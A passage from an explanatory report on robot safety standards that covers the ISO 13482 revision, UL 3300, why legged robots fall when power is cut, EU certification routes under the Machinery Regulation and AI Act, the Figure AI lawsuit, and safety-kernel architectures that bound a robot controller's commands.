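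The revision extends the standard to professional service robots but no longer covers machines that carry people. The draft that ISO put to a vote in August 2024 excludes toys, robots faster than 20 km/h, and cleaning robots and lawn mowers, which have their own standards. It does apply to robots sold for use in both warehouses and lobbies.

| Subject | What the 2024 draft contains |
|---|---|
| Stops | Clauses on stopping functions, braking, restart interlocks and moving the robot in an emergency; an example test of braking distance |
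| Speed | A clause on speed control; a "hazardous speed" is one that creates an unacceptable risk |
| Separation | Clauses on sensing objects and the travel surface and on limiting the robot's space; a reference to ISO 13855 for approach speeds |
| Contact | Clauses on collisions, intended contact and force control; an "allowed contact" is one that the manufacturer permits |
| Balance | Clauses on stability control and on instability during travel, with a load and after a collision |

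These definitions leave a lot to the manufacturer's risk assessment. A speed of 0.5 m/s might be acceptable for a 5 kg robot and hazardous for one weighing 100 kg. The draft also requires manufacturers who use the figures in ISO 13855 to consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". A designer who keeps the walking speed of 1.6 m/s for a lobby robot would therefore have to justify it.

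Annex C of the draft, which is binding, contains the reliability requirements for safety functions. The required levels appear only in ISO's paid text, but they are based on a risk estimate much like the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, which gives an idea of what to expect. On that graph, if a lobby robot is heavy enough to break a toddler's leg and people pass it all day, its protective stop needs PL d where they can get out of the way and PL e where they can't. If the robot can cause only bruises, the levels fall to PL b and PL c. Making a public robot lighter and slower can therefore do more for safety than buying better safety electronics.

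IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (May 2026) described the revision as moving into final approval. Publication of the revision remains unconfirmed.

### UL 3300 in North America

The United States and Canada have a separate standard for robots used around untrained people. The scope of UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), usually called UL 3300, includes commercial robots that work without a trained person stepping in. It applies in addition to the safety standards for the product's other functions. For example, a robot that makes coffee would have to meet the rules for coffee machines as well as UL 3300's rules for its movement.

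A robot must not endanger people in normal use or foreseeable misuse, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. For example, a manufacturer should expect that a guest might sit on a delivery robot. UL Standards & Engagement lists mobility, handling of objects and classes of user among the subjects that need safeguards. Its *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) gives restaurants, grocery stores and banks as examples of places where robots are used.

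The two standards overlap, and UL Solutions, a testing company, certifies robots to both. Neither standard has settled the question of humanoids (robots built roughly like people) in the home, and Prather and Keller still list consumer certification by UL as something these robots need.

### Why cutting the power makes a two-legged robot fall

An object stays upright without active balancing as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. On a four-wheeled robot, this area is large and hardly changes. MiR's *Safety functions overview*, a manual for wheeled robots, therefore specifies a category 0 emergency stop with spring-applied brakes, which leaves the robot upright.

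A walking robot's feet enclose a small area that changes with every step. A category 0 stop in the middle of a step has these effects:

1. The robot is already leaning towards the place where its raised foot should land.
2. The motors lose power, so the raised leg doesn't get there in time and the standing ankle cannot push the body back.
3. If the joints have no brakes, the knees fold and the robot slumps. If springs lock the joints, it topples like a post.
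4. Gravity pulls harder on the leaning body the further it tilts, so the fall speeds up.

Prather and Keller give the average size of current humanoids as 163 cm and 66 kg. A rigid, uniform post of that size, starting from rest at a lean of 5 degrees, takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. Its top lands at √(3gL), or almost 7 m/s, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the height. In the earlier contact example, the limit against a person's chest was 0.63 m/s. The fall releases about 530 joules, more than 300 times the energy corresponding to that chest limit, though only part of it would go into the person underneath.

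These figures are rough because a real robot bends and may catch itself on something. But they support the warning in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be worse than the danger that prompted the stop.

A category 2 stop lets a two-legged robot keep balancing. The standstill monitoring has to tolerate the small movements this requires, but if the robot moves too far, the monitoring cuts the power, which makes the robot fall.

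### Ways to stop a robot that balances

The designer can accept the fall, prevent it or choose a body that doesn't need to balance. The distances below assume a stationary robot, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s and the earlier allowances of 0.26 m.

| Method | What has to keep working during the stop | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power and keep people beyond the fall | Nothing, once the power is off | About 4.0 m |
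| Crouch or sit for 1 second, then cut the power | Balance control and leg motors | About 2.0 m |
| Stay standing under redundant balance control | Balance control and leg motors, for as long as the robot stands | No allowance for a fall |
| Use a wide wheeled base | Brakes, and limits on speed, reach and load | No allowance for a fall within those limits |

A larger separation distance has to cover the robot's height, because it may fall in any direction, plus the 2.08 m that a person walks while the robot reacts and falls. Raised arms would add more. A circle with a radius of 4 m covers about 50 m², which is larger than most living rooms. This might suit a part of a warehouse that people seldom enter, but the robot would fall every time someone entered.

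**A controlled crouch** is a category 1 stop. In this example it halves the distance, and the robot has less far to fall if the crouch fails near the end. But the designer can use the shorter distance only if the crouch is reliable enough, so balance control becomes part of the safety function. Slides from Fraunhofer IPA already list stability control for two-legged robots as an example of a protective measure under ISO 13849.

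If the fault is in the balance software or a knee motor, the crouch fails when it is most needed. It may also be impossible on a staircase, and it could crush someone's foot. Prather and Keller point out that such intermediate movements can create new hazards, although most safety standards forbid a stop from doing so. The same difficulty applies to a safety kernel. Its fallback motion can be simple braking for an arm on a fixed base, but for a two-legged robot it has to keep the robot balanced until it is down.

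If two redundant balance controllers on a legged robot give conflicting outputs, the robot can't cut the power as an ordinary safety controller does, because it could fall. It needs a third controller to resolve the conflict, or dependable self-tests that show which of the two is wrong. Extra controllers don't help if a knee motor fails or both feet slip on wet tiles.

A wheeled base avoids most of the problem if it is wide and heavy enough to stand without power. The robot could still tip over by braking hard or reaching out with a heavy load, so safety functions would have to limit both. Comparing a measured speed or reach with a limit is much easier to assess than balancing. A base that balances on two wheels doesn't have this advantage, because it also falls when the power goes off. For a first generation of home robots, a stable base looks like the better choice, even though it cannot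 climb stairs.

### The planned standard for balancing robots

ISO began work on a standard for balancing robots because its other standards left them out. The proposal, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment in 2025, noted that these robots were already used in industrial facilities and that ISO 3691-4 excluded them.

The committee draft ISO/CD 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ISO, they can have any number of legs, wheels and arms and may travel over ground of varying height. The draft excludes robots that people ride, wear or steer continuously. It also excludes some hazards, including those of vertical surfaces, explosive atmospheres and loads such as molten metal. A planned second part will cover deploying the robots in a particular installation.

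The draft does not cover humanoids in homes or hotels and refers readers to ISO 13482 instead. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise instability caused by failure or foreseeable misuse. Prather and Keller note that for stability it refers to wheelchair standards, which do not deal with machines that balance themselves or change their footing. The revision's new clauses may improve on this.

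In June 2026, the committee was consulting on the draft. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work started in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication in mid-2028. DIN also lists the document as a planned European standard. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028, which may be before the standard is published.

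### What the experts have not solved

According to Novanta, one difficulty for the working group is writing rules that are clear enough to ensure safety without prescribing a technology that may soon be out of date. The group wants to define the outcome and let manufacturers decide how to achieve it. That requires a way to measure the outcome, and no published standard contains one for balance.

Prather and Keller doubt that performance levels are enough here. An hourly failure rate suits a relay that wears out, but a robot whose components all work can still fall if someone bumps into it on a slippery floor. Suppose people bump into a robot once an hour and it recovers from 999 of every 1,000 bumps. It then falls once in 1,000 hours on average. If each fall counted as a dangerous failure, the rate would be 10⁻³ per hour, 1,000 times the highest rate permitted for PL d.

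Testing alone could hardly close this gap. To show with 95% confidence that the robot falls less than once in a million bumps, testers would need about three million bumps without a fall. They would also have to choose bumps and floors that represent real use. The study group points to the car industry, which uses ISO 26262 for faults and a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Robot standards would probably need a similar division.

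The group recommends a set of standard tests that vary the task, the surroundings and the disturbance, such as a push while the robot is lifting a box. Committees could then set a minimum result for each use. A robot could also monitor its own stability and switch to a safer mode before it starts to fall. An early crouch on a good floor is more likely to succeed than a late one, but relying on the stability measurement to trigger it would make that measurement part of the safety function.

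Some groundwork exists. A committee at ASTM International, another standards organisation, has more than 20 published test methods for emergency-response robots, and testers regularly use them on four-legged machines. EUROBench, a five-year European project, developed balance tests that no standard has yet adopted. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather), the study group's leader proposes that bodies such as ASTM and IEEE define the measurements while ISO and ANSI decide how a robot must behave when it loses its balance.

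China has a particular interest in the outcome, since the study group found more humanoid models and manufacturers there than in any other country. The group also describes a forthcoming Chinese document, the *Shanghai University Humanoid Embodied Intelligence Standard*, which classifies humanoids by several factors of "intelligence". This classification is no substitute for a physical safety standard, because it would not establish how a robot stops or whom it might hit if it falls. Buyers might use it to learn what a robot can do.

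### Whether homes need new tests

The strongest public criticism of the ISO 13482 revision comes from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, Lee argues that safety in a home depends on how people and the robot react to each other, so it is not a fixed property of the machine. An older person might step back from an approaching robot and trip over a rug, even if the robot kept its distance throughout.

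Lee complains that the standard mentions hazards of this kind, such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, without binding criteria or test methods for them. The 2024 draft has verification and validation clauses for most of its hazards, including autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot, and its annexes include example methods for evaluating braking distance and boarding lifts. IEEE Spectrum's introduction therefore goes too far when it states, more broadly than Lee, that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods.

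The technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 describes test methods for the 2014 edition, and a companion report contains worked risk assessments, including ISO's examples of high-risk and low-risk mobile servants. The manufacturer decides which tests are necessary and with what settings, and ISO allows tests that are not in ISO/TR 23482-1 if the risk assessment justifies them. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers everything from exoskeletons to robot waiters, but it also means that two manufacturers can test similar home robots quite differently and both claim to follow the standard.

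Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal. The existing figures for walking speed and pain describe mostly adults, so adults are already the implicit norm. Lee wants older adults to have a say in the working groups because they are often the intended users of care robots. They are unlikely to be able to set an injury limit from their own experience, but they might well point out that they cannot step aside in half a second, or that they hold on to furniture, and possibly robots, as they walk.

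Prather and Keller consider most warehouse risks manageable with existing standards, with exceptions such as handovers and crowded aisles. They rank close physical care of elderly and disabled people among the uses with the highest stakes. Their assessment of general home assistants is less convincing. They list privacy, overreliance and limited ability in cluttered rooms as the main risks, but not physical safety, even though another chapter of the same report warns that a humanoid weighing over 60 kg could fall on a toddler.

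Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies training data for AI, has a different proposal. According to Koetsier, Cass wants manufacturers to show that their robots learn continuously from failures and unexpected situations, and thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires. iMerit would profit from such a requirement, but the point about unexpected situations is sound. However, continuous learning is hard to reconcile with safety assessment, because each change to software in a safety function requires repeating the affected checks. A manufacturer could use the failures to improve the ordinary control software and leave the stop function as the assessor approved it.

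Research is of limited help to the committees. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, and found that standards lagged behind the technology.

For a slow, light robot on a stable base, the existing methods probably cover most physical hazards, if the manufacturer replaces the figures for adults where children or frail people are present. Testers can measure how far such a robot travels before it stops and how hard it presses. A two-legged home robot needs tests that don't exist yet, starting with a test of whether it can get safely to the floor after being pushed on a rug with a child beside it.

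## Who certifies the safety functions

For most robots sold in the European Union, the manufacturer that calculates and tests the stop function may also decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### What "independently certified" can mean

If a brochure calls the warehouse robot's protective stop "independently certified", the phrase could mean that the stop works without the ordinary control software, that someone other than its designers checked it, or that the law required an outside organisation to assess it. A stop can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a robot maker could build a stop with its own sensors, processors and contactors and have the engineers who designed it approve it. A laboratory could also accurately certify the electrical safety of a robot whose only stop command runs through the ordinary software.

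The standards require the stop function to be separate from ordinary control and the person who checks it to have some independence. Under ISO 13849, people who did not design the safety function should validate it, but they can be colleagues in the same company. IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A different person may be enough at SIL 1, but SIL 3 requires a separate department or organisation.

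ISO does not certify products, and neither standard requires a manufacturer to hire an outside firm to do so. Any such requirement comes from legislation or from a contract, for example with a customer or insurer who insists on a certificate.

### The routes in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), bases the choice of assessor on Annex I, a two-part list of product categories with a serious inherent risk. Where the law requires an outside assessor, the assessor must be a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for the purpose.

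| Place in Annex I | Examples that matter for robots | Who may assess the product |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most complete robots; emergency stop devices | The manufacturer |
| Part B | Protective devices that detect people (point 15); logic units for safety functions (point 17) | The manufacturer, if it follows suitable standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
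| Part A | Safety components (point 5) and built-in safety systems (point 6) that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour" | A notified body |

A manufacturer that assesses its own product compiles the technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The regulation calls this internal production control, or module A. No outsider has to see the documents before the product goes on sale, though authorities can investigate later and order a recall.

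Under Article 25(2), manufacturers cannot self-assess products in Part A and must use one of three other procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it (modules B and C). Under full quality assurance, the body assesses the manufacturer's whole system for designing and producing the product (module H). In unit verification, it examines each product, which suits one-off installations (module G). The notified body's number then follows the CE mark, so a mark without a number usually means that the manufacturer assessed the machine itself. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product in every case.

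A laser scanner or safety controller sold separately falls under Part B. If a robot maker builds its own safety controller into its robots, the controller seems to fall outside Part B, because the regulation defines a safety component as one that is "independently placed on the market". Since the robot is not listed either, its maker can apparently assess the controller along with everything else. Point 6 of Part A prevents this for machine learning by explicitly covering built-in systems, though the notified body has to assess only the learning system.

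A safety kernel's classification may depend on how a company sells it. The regulation's general list of safety components has separate entries for logic units and for software that ensures safety functions, but of the two, only logic units appear in Annex I. A conventionally programmed kernel on its own controller board would probably be a logic unit. The same kernel sold purely as software might fall outside Part B, although the risk to people would be the same.

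### Why self-assessment depends on a list of standards

Makers of Part B products may self-assess only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if suitable standards are missing. Either must be specific to the product category and cover all the relevant safety requirements.

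Citation has been slow. A March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on public access to harmonised standards raised the question of who may charge for them. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then stopped offering standards for citation. They resumed in October 2024 with standards they had developed themselves, but the copyright problem remained for those from ISO and IEC, which include most of the general machinery standards.

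The 2025 editions of both parts of ISO 10218 reached the Official Journal on 7 September 2026. However, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cites them under the old Machinery Directive and repeals the entire list on 20 January 2027, 135 days after publication, when the new regulation starts to apply.

The Commission plans to transfer most of the list to the new regulation. On 21 October 2026, IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported that the first list was still being prepared and was due before the end of the year. Some standards will probably carry restrictions because they do not cover new or changed requirements. The Commission showed an example that month for a standard on rubber-processing machines, where the possible restrictions concerned control systems, moving parts and protection against tampering with software or data.

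Under a restriction like this, the manufacturer of an ordinary robot can still assess the robot itself but has to show by other means that it meets the requirements the standard misses. For a laser scanner, the restriction could change who does the assessment, because the standard would no longer cover all the requirements. When an industry representative asked for an exemption in case standards were late, the European Commission replied that manufacturers could not legally avoid third-party assessment. Browne (2026), an engineer at the testing company Intertek, therefore calls timely publication of standards "critically important" for manufacturers that want to assess high-risk machinery themselves.

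The transition is easier for products that already have a certificate. Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, and dealers can keep selling machines that were lawfully placed on the market before the deadline. However, a robot maker whose new model is due in February 2027 needs to plan for the new rules.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

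The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers train most models before sale and then freeze their parameters. Whether such models belong in Part A is disputed.

On the narrow reading, Part A covers only models that continue to learn in use. This is the more natural meaning of "self-evolving", and other passages support it. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests that the change happens after sale. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the German text of the regulation, similarly describes machines that can learn to carry out new actions and become more autonomous, which a frozen model does not do.

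Intertek (2025) defends the wide reading, under which Part A would cover most machine learning in safety functions, including pre-trained neural networks with fixed parameters. It argues that a model's behaviour evolved during training and that the model can respond to situations its designers never programmed, so freezing it does not remove the risk that concerned the legislators. Intertek refers to "expert interpretations" without naming any, and it sells certification services, so it would benefit if more products needed outside assessment.

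The purpose of Part A better supports the wide reading. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs there if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new technology. Both conditions can apply to a frozen model. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, pointed out that designers of neural networks often cannot explain a system's behaviour even after the fact. This difficulty remains after training ends.

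The narrow reading would also leave Part A with very little to cover. Since the regulation forbids hazardous changes to safety settings during learning, few manufacturers are likely to sell a safety function that retrains itself in use. Still, the legislators may have intended a small category. The wording favours the narrow reading, since they could have written "machine learning" without "self-evolving" to include every trained model, but the purpose favours the wide one.

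For the warehouse robot, suppose the maker adds a frozen neural network that looks for people in camera images and triggers the protective stop. On the wide reading, a notified body has to assess the network. On the narrow reading, the answer depends on how the maker obtained it:

- If the maker bought the detector as a separate product, it is a protective device under Part B. Its supplier would still need a notified body unless a harmonised standard covered learned detectors, and the sensor types listed in ISO 13855 do not include one.
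- If the maker developed the detector and built it into the robot, it could apparently assess the detector itself.

The dispute therefore matters most for robot companies that develop their own perception systems, as many makers of AI-driven robots do. It does not affect the AI controller that chooses which crate to lift, as long as that controller performs no safety function. A conventionally programmed kernel that supervises the controller also falls outside Part A, because it does not learn.

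A company might retrain its detector every month and send the new version to all its robots. Each version is frozen, but the robots' behaviour still changes over their lives. A notified body's approval of one version does not automatically extend to the next. If the warehouse operator retrains the detector in a way the manufacturer did not plan for, this may count as a "substantial modification" if it creates or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary. The operator would then take on the manufacturer's duty to assess the modified machine.

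The Commission has not settled the question, but it is preparing a guide to the regulation. One of the drafting groups covers AI-based safety functions and software as a safety component. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group responsible for the guide had not fully approved the AI text by October 2026. On 5 November, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters, which cover tampering and control systems, seats, vibration and overhead power lines. Even the finished guide will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

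Until then, a cautious maker of a built-in detector would involve a notified body. An unnecessary outside assessment takes time and money, but a company that wrongly relies on its own assessment could have to withdraw its robots from sale.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These were originally due to apply directly to machinery, so the maker of a learned safety component would have had to comply with both the Act and machinery law. At the expert group's meeting in April 2025, Ireland asked whether such a maker would need two notified bodies, one for machinery and one for AI, and the Commission had no definite answer.

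The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery in July 2026. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but its technical requirements no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

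The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical rules and its provisions on quality management, logging, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until harmonised machinery standards for AI exist, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards under the AI Act will have the same presumption of conformity.

The main argument for the change is that it avoids duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational risk organisation, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The German machine builders' association VDMA campaigned for this kind of relief, arguing in PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that machine safety law was already strict, including for AI, and that simplification need not create loopholes. A single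 assessment may also be better engineering, because an assessor who sees only the neural network cannot judge whether the robot's brakes are fast enough to make up for the network's delays.

The main objection is that the replacement rules do not exist yet. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers writing about the provisional agreement in May, noted that it was meant to preserve an equivalent level of protection. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that legislators received the machinery amendment at short notice and that it was contentious for a long time.

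Expertise is another concern. At the April 2025 meeting, the representative of CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines used AI for safety. Standards for self-evolving machinery were among the priority work due by January 2026, but IBF Solutions reports that the standards bodies missed the deadline for some of that work. The omnibus also introduces codes that specify which kinds of AI a notified body under the AI Act is competent to assess, such as systems that process images. The list has no code for machinery, because machinery now falls under its own law. Notified bodies under the Machinery Regulation will need an equally careful check that they understand neural networks.

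The change also makes the meaning of "self-evolving" more important. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act classifies a safety component as high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a robot does not need that assessment, it may also be exempt from the requirements in the delegated acts, which apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) provide a general method for classifying products and allow for more detailed guidance for individual sectors.

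Combining the assessments seems sensible because the stop function has to work as a whole. No one can judge whether people near robots will be as well protected as under the original plan until the delegated acts appear. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements and the rules for Part A will apply from January 2027.

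### The United States

American law places the main duty on the employer that uses an industrial robot, whereas EU machinery law places it on the manufacturer before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It enforces general rules on guarding machines and locking off their power during maintenance, and employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

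The American robot standard, R15.06-2025, is voluntary and does not require an outside certifier. OSHA can still use it as evidence that an employer knew about a hazard and had a practical way to reduce it. Customers can also make compliance a condition of purchase.

OSHA requires outside certification for some products, including much of the electrical equipment used at work. It recognises private companies such as UL Solutions and Intertek as nationally recognised testing laboratories for this purpose. Their mark shows that a product meets a particular test standard, so a buyer has to check which one. A certificate for protection against fire and electric shock does not show that a robot's protective stop reaches PL d.

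A legal requirement for third-party validation can block a technique if no organisation offers that validation. In 1988, OSHA allowed mechanical presses to start their next stroke automatically once a light curtain detected that the operator's hands had left the danger zone. Because the light curtain both protected the operator and started the machine, the rule required an OSHA-recognised third party to validate the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on this role, so employers could not legally use the technique. Part A of the European list could have a similar effect if too few notified bodies can assess machine learning.

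OSHA's rules do not cover a family using a robot at home. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous consumer products, but it generally does not approve them before sale. Certification to UL 3300 may therefore depend largely on whether retailers and insurers ask for it.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court. CNBC reported that Gruendel says he lost his job in September, days after making detailed safety complaints. According to the legal complaint, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot cutting a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

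Gruendel alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after presenting it to investors and dropped a project to certify the robot's emergency stop. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. Those statements date from the week of the filing, before any court had ruled on the claims.

Even if Figure did drop the certification project, that would not prove the emergency stop was defective, and dropping the project would not necessarily have been illegal. No OSHA rule specifically requires certification of a humanoid's emergency stop, and the EU's Annex I does not list emergency stop devices. Even a certified emergency stop could cause a two-legged robot to fall.

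The case raises the question of how independent an employee can be. A safety engineer who did not design the stop function may satisfy the standard's requirement for a separate checker, but is still paid by the company. An outside assessor also has a commercial interest in keeping a client, though a notified body risks losing its designation if it approves unsafe products.

### What a component certificate leaves out

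Integrators often build a stop function from certified parts, such as a scanner, a safety controller and drives. Each certificate applies only if the part is unmodified and the integrator follows the manufacturer's instructions. The scanner's certificate may cover how quickly it detects a leg, for example within 80 milliseconds, but not whether the integrator made the protective field long enough, mounted the scanner at the right height or connected it to the correct input.

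The integrator also has to assess the combination by adding up the parts' failure rates and testing the complete function on site, for example by placing a test object in the zone and measuring where the robot stops.

Under EU law, a robot arm on its own is partly completed machinery, so its maker issues a declaration of incorporation covering the requirements the arm can meet by itself. The company that builds the arm into a finished application must assess the whole application and sign the declaration of conformity, even if the arm came with a voluntary certificate from a well-known laboratory.

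A certificate for a safety kernel would have the same limits. It might show that the kernel reliably blocks any command that would move the arm faster than 0.32 m/s at the packing bench, the speed calculated earlier for a trapped hand. The integrator would still have to measure whether that speed is slow enough for the gripper and crates in that warehouse.

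## What a safety kernel is and where it sits

The idea of a safety kernel comes from computer security. In 1972, a study for the US Air Force proposed protecting secret data with one small, isolated program. Every request had to pass through the program, which had to enforce the rules correctly and resist changes by other software. If it met these requirements, designers could treat everything else on the computer as untrustworthy.

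### From secret files to moving machines

In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could prevent accidents. He concluded that it could, within limits, because a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur. These are forbidden actions, such as moving an arm too fast.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, set out what Rushby's guarantee requires. The safety rule may refer only to things the kernel controls, and it must hold whatever the software outside the kernel does:

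**∀α ∈ op∗: P(α)**

Here, P is the safety rule, op∗ is the set of all possible sequences of operations, and α is any one of those sequences. For a traffic light, P might be that at least one of two conflicting directions always shows red. An assessor can check this rule by examining the few operations that change a light, without examining the rest of the controller's source code, which could exceed 10 megabytes.

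A safety kernel can guarantee only what it controls. It cannot guarantee that a robot arm never hits anyone, because that depends partly on where people walk. It can guarantee that the arm never exceeds the speed permitted for the distance the sensors measure. Whether that protects anyone depends on the sensors, the brakes and the formula used to calculate the separation distance.

In 1994, Knight and Wika's *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* applied the idea of a safety kernel to two real machines: an experimental device that used magnets to steer a small metal seed through a patient's brain, and a research reactor. They found 42 safety rules for the device and 43 for the reactor. For example, the kernel had to set the magnet currents to zero if the seed moved faster than 2 mm/s. The rules for both machines fell into the same general categories, which suggested that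 one kernel could serve many machines with different settings.

In *On the enforcement of software safety policies*, Wika and Knight (1995) went on to define which rules a kernel should enforce. Wika's dissertation of the same year, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, concluded that a kernel could feasibly enforce rules tied directly to the operation of a device, even when some components failed. Such rules include a speed limit for the warehouse robot's arm, but not a ban on stacking a heavy crate on a fragile one, because the kernel would need to know what is in the crates.

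Cutting the current is an acceptable response for a magnet, but many machines need another controller to take over. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller that usually performs less well, and a monitor that selects which one runs the machine. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on working systems. According to Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, the key to reliability is a simple, dependable core. Building several different versions of a complex program can even make a system less reliable. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, described Simplex more broadly as a way to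 combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Aviation turned this research into a standard. NASA traces it to the agency's own work on small drones, which attracted the interest of the US aviation regulator. The standards organisation ASTM published F3269 in 2017 and a second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its term for the approach is run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the working group's draft of the second edition, which adds two requirements that matter for robots:

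- The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the assurance level required for the task the untrusted function performs. A kernel cannot have a lower grade than the danger calls for.
- At every operating point, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. The designer has to close any gap or forbid operation there. If the warehouse robot's brakes cannot hold it on a steep ramp, for example, it may not use the ramp.

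The aviation examples have advantages that a warehouse robot lacks. In one, a human pilot can take over if both the learning autopilot and its recovery function fail. In another, a cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which is tolerable because it flies over unpopulated land. The warehouse robot has no pilot, and people may be less than a metre away.

### Why a kernel cannot make the right thing happen

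If a safety kernel is the only route to the motors, it can block any command from the rest of the software, but it cannot make that software send a command that is needed. Rushby therefore limited the kernel's guarantee to faults of commission and excluded faults of omission, which are failures to do something required.

Two of Knight and Wika's reactor rules show the difference. One is that the control rods must not move out faster than 1.5 mm/s, which a kernel can enforce by refusing faster commands. The other is that the regulating rod's position must be adjusted at least once a second. If the control software crashes, it sends no commands for the kernel to refuse, so something else has to move the rod.

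In Ammann's example, a published traffic-light program switched one direction from green straight to red, without yellow. Ammann's kernel would block this change and then keep the other direction from turning green. Nobody would crash, but the waiting drivers would be stuck indefinitely unless the controller recovered from the error.

A robot that waits indefinitely may be safe if it is standing still. But suppose the warehouse robot is rolling towards someone at 1 m/s when its AI controller freezes. If the drives keep following their last command, a kernel that only inspects new commands cannot stop the robot, because no new command arrives. One remedy is to make each permission to move expire. For example, the drives could start braking unless they receive a newly approved command every 20 milliseconds. The kernel could then stop the robot by withholding approval. If the person is walking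 towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the 20-millisecond wait adds about 5 cm to the separation distance.

This works because the drives can brake without further instructions and standing still is usually safe. Braking is not enough for a two-legged robot or for an arm that has to move to release a trapped person. These robots need a fallback motion, and the controller that carries it out must be as reliable as the kernel, even though the controller may be much harder to verify.

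### Conditions a robot's kernel must meet

**Every command has to pass through the kernel.** On the warehouse robot, this includes commands to the gripper, because opening it can drop a crate on someone's foot. It also includes less obvious commands, such as those a technician sends remotely and those that release a brake or change the kernel's own speed limit.

**Nothing may bypass or disturb the kernel.** Running the kernel as a separate program on the same computer does not guarantee this, because the AI controller might overwrite the kernel's memory or occupy the processor for so long that the check comes too late. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) quotes a 1991 case study that recommends looking for errors in noncritical software that has a "hidden interface" to the safety-critical part through shared data and system services. The article's remedy is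 a fault containment region, a part of the system that outside faults cannot harm and whose own faults cannot spread.

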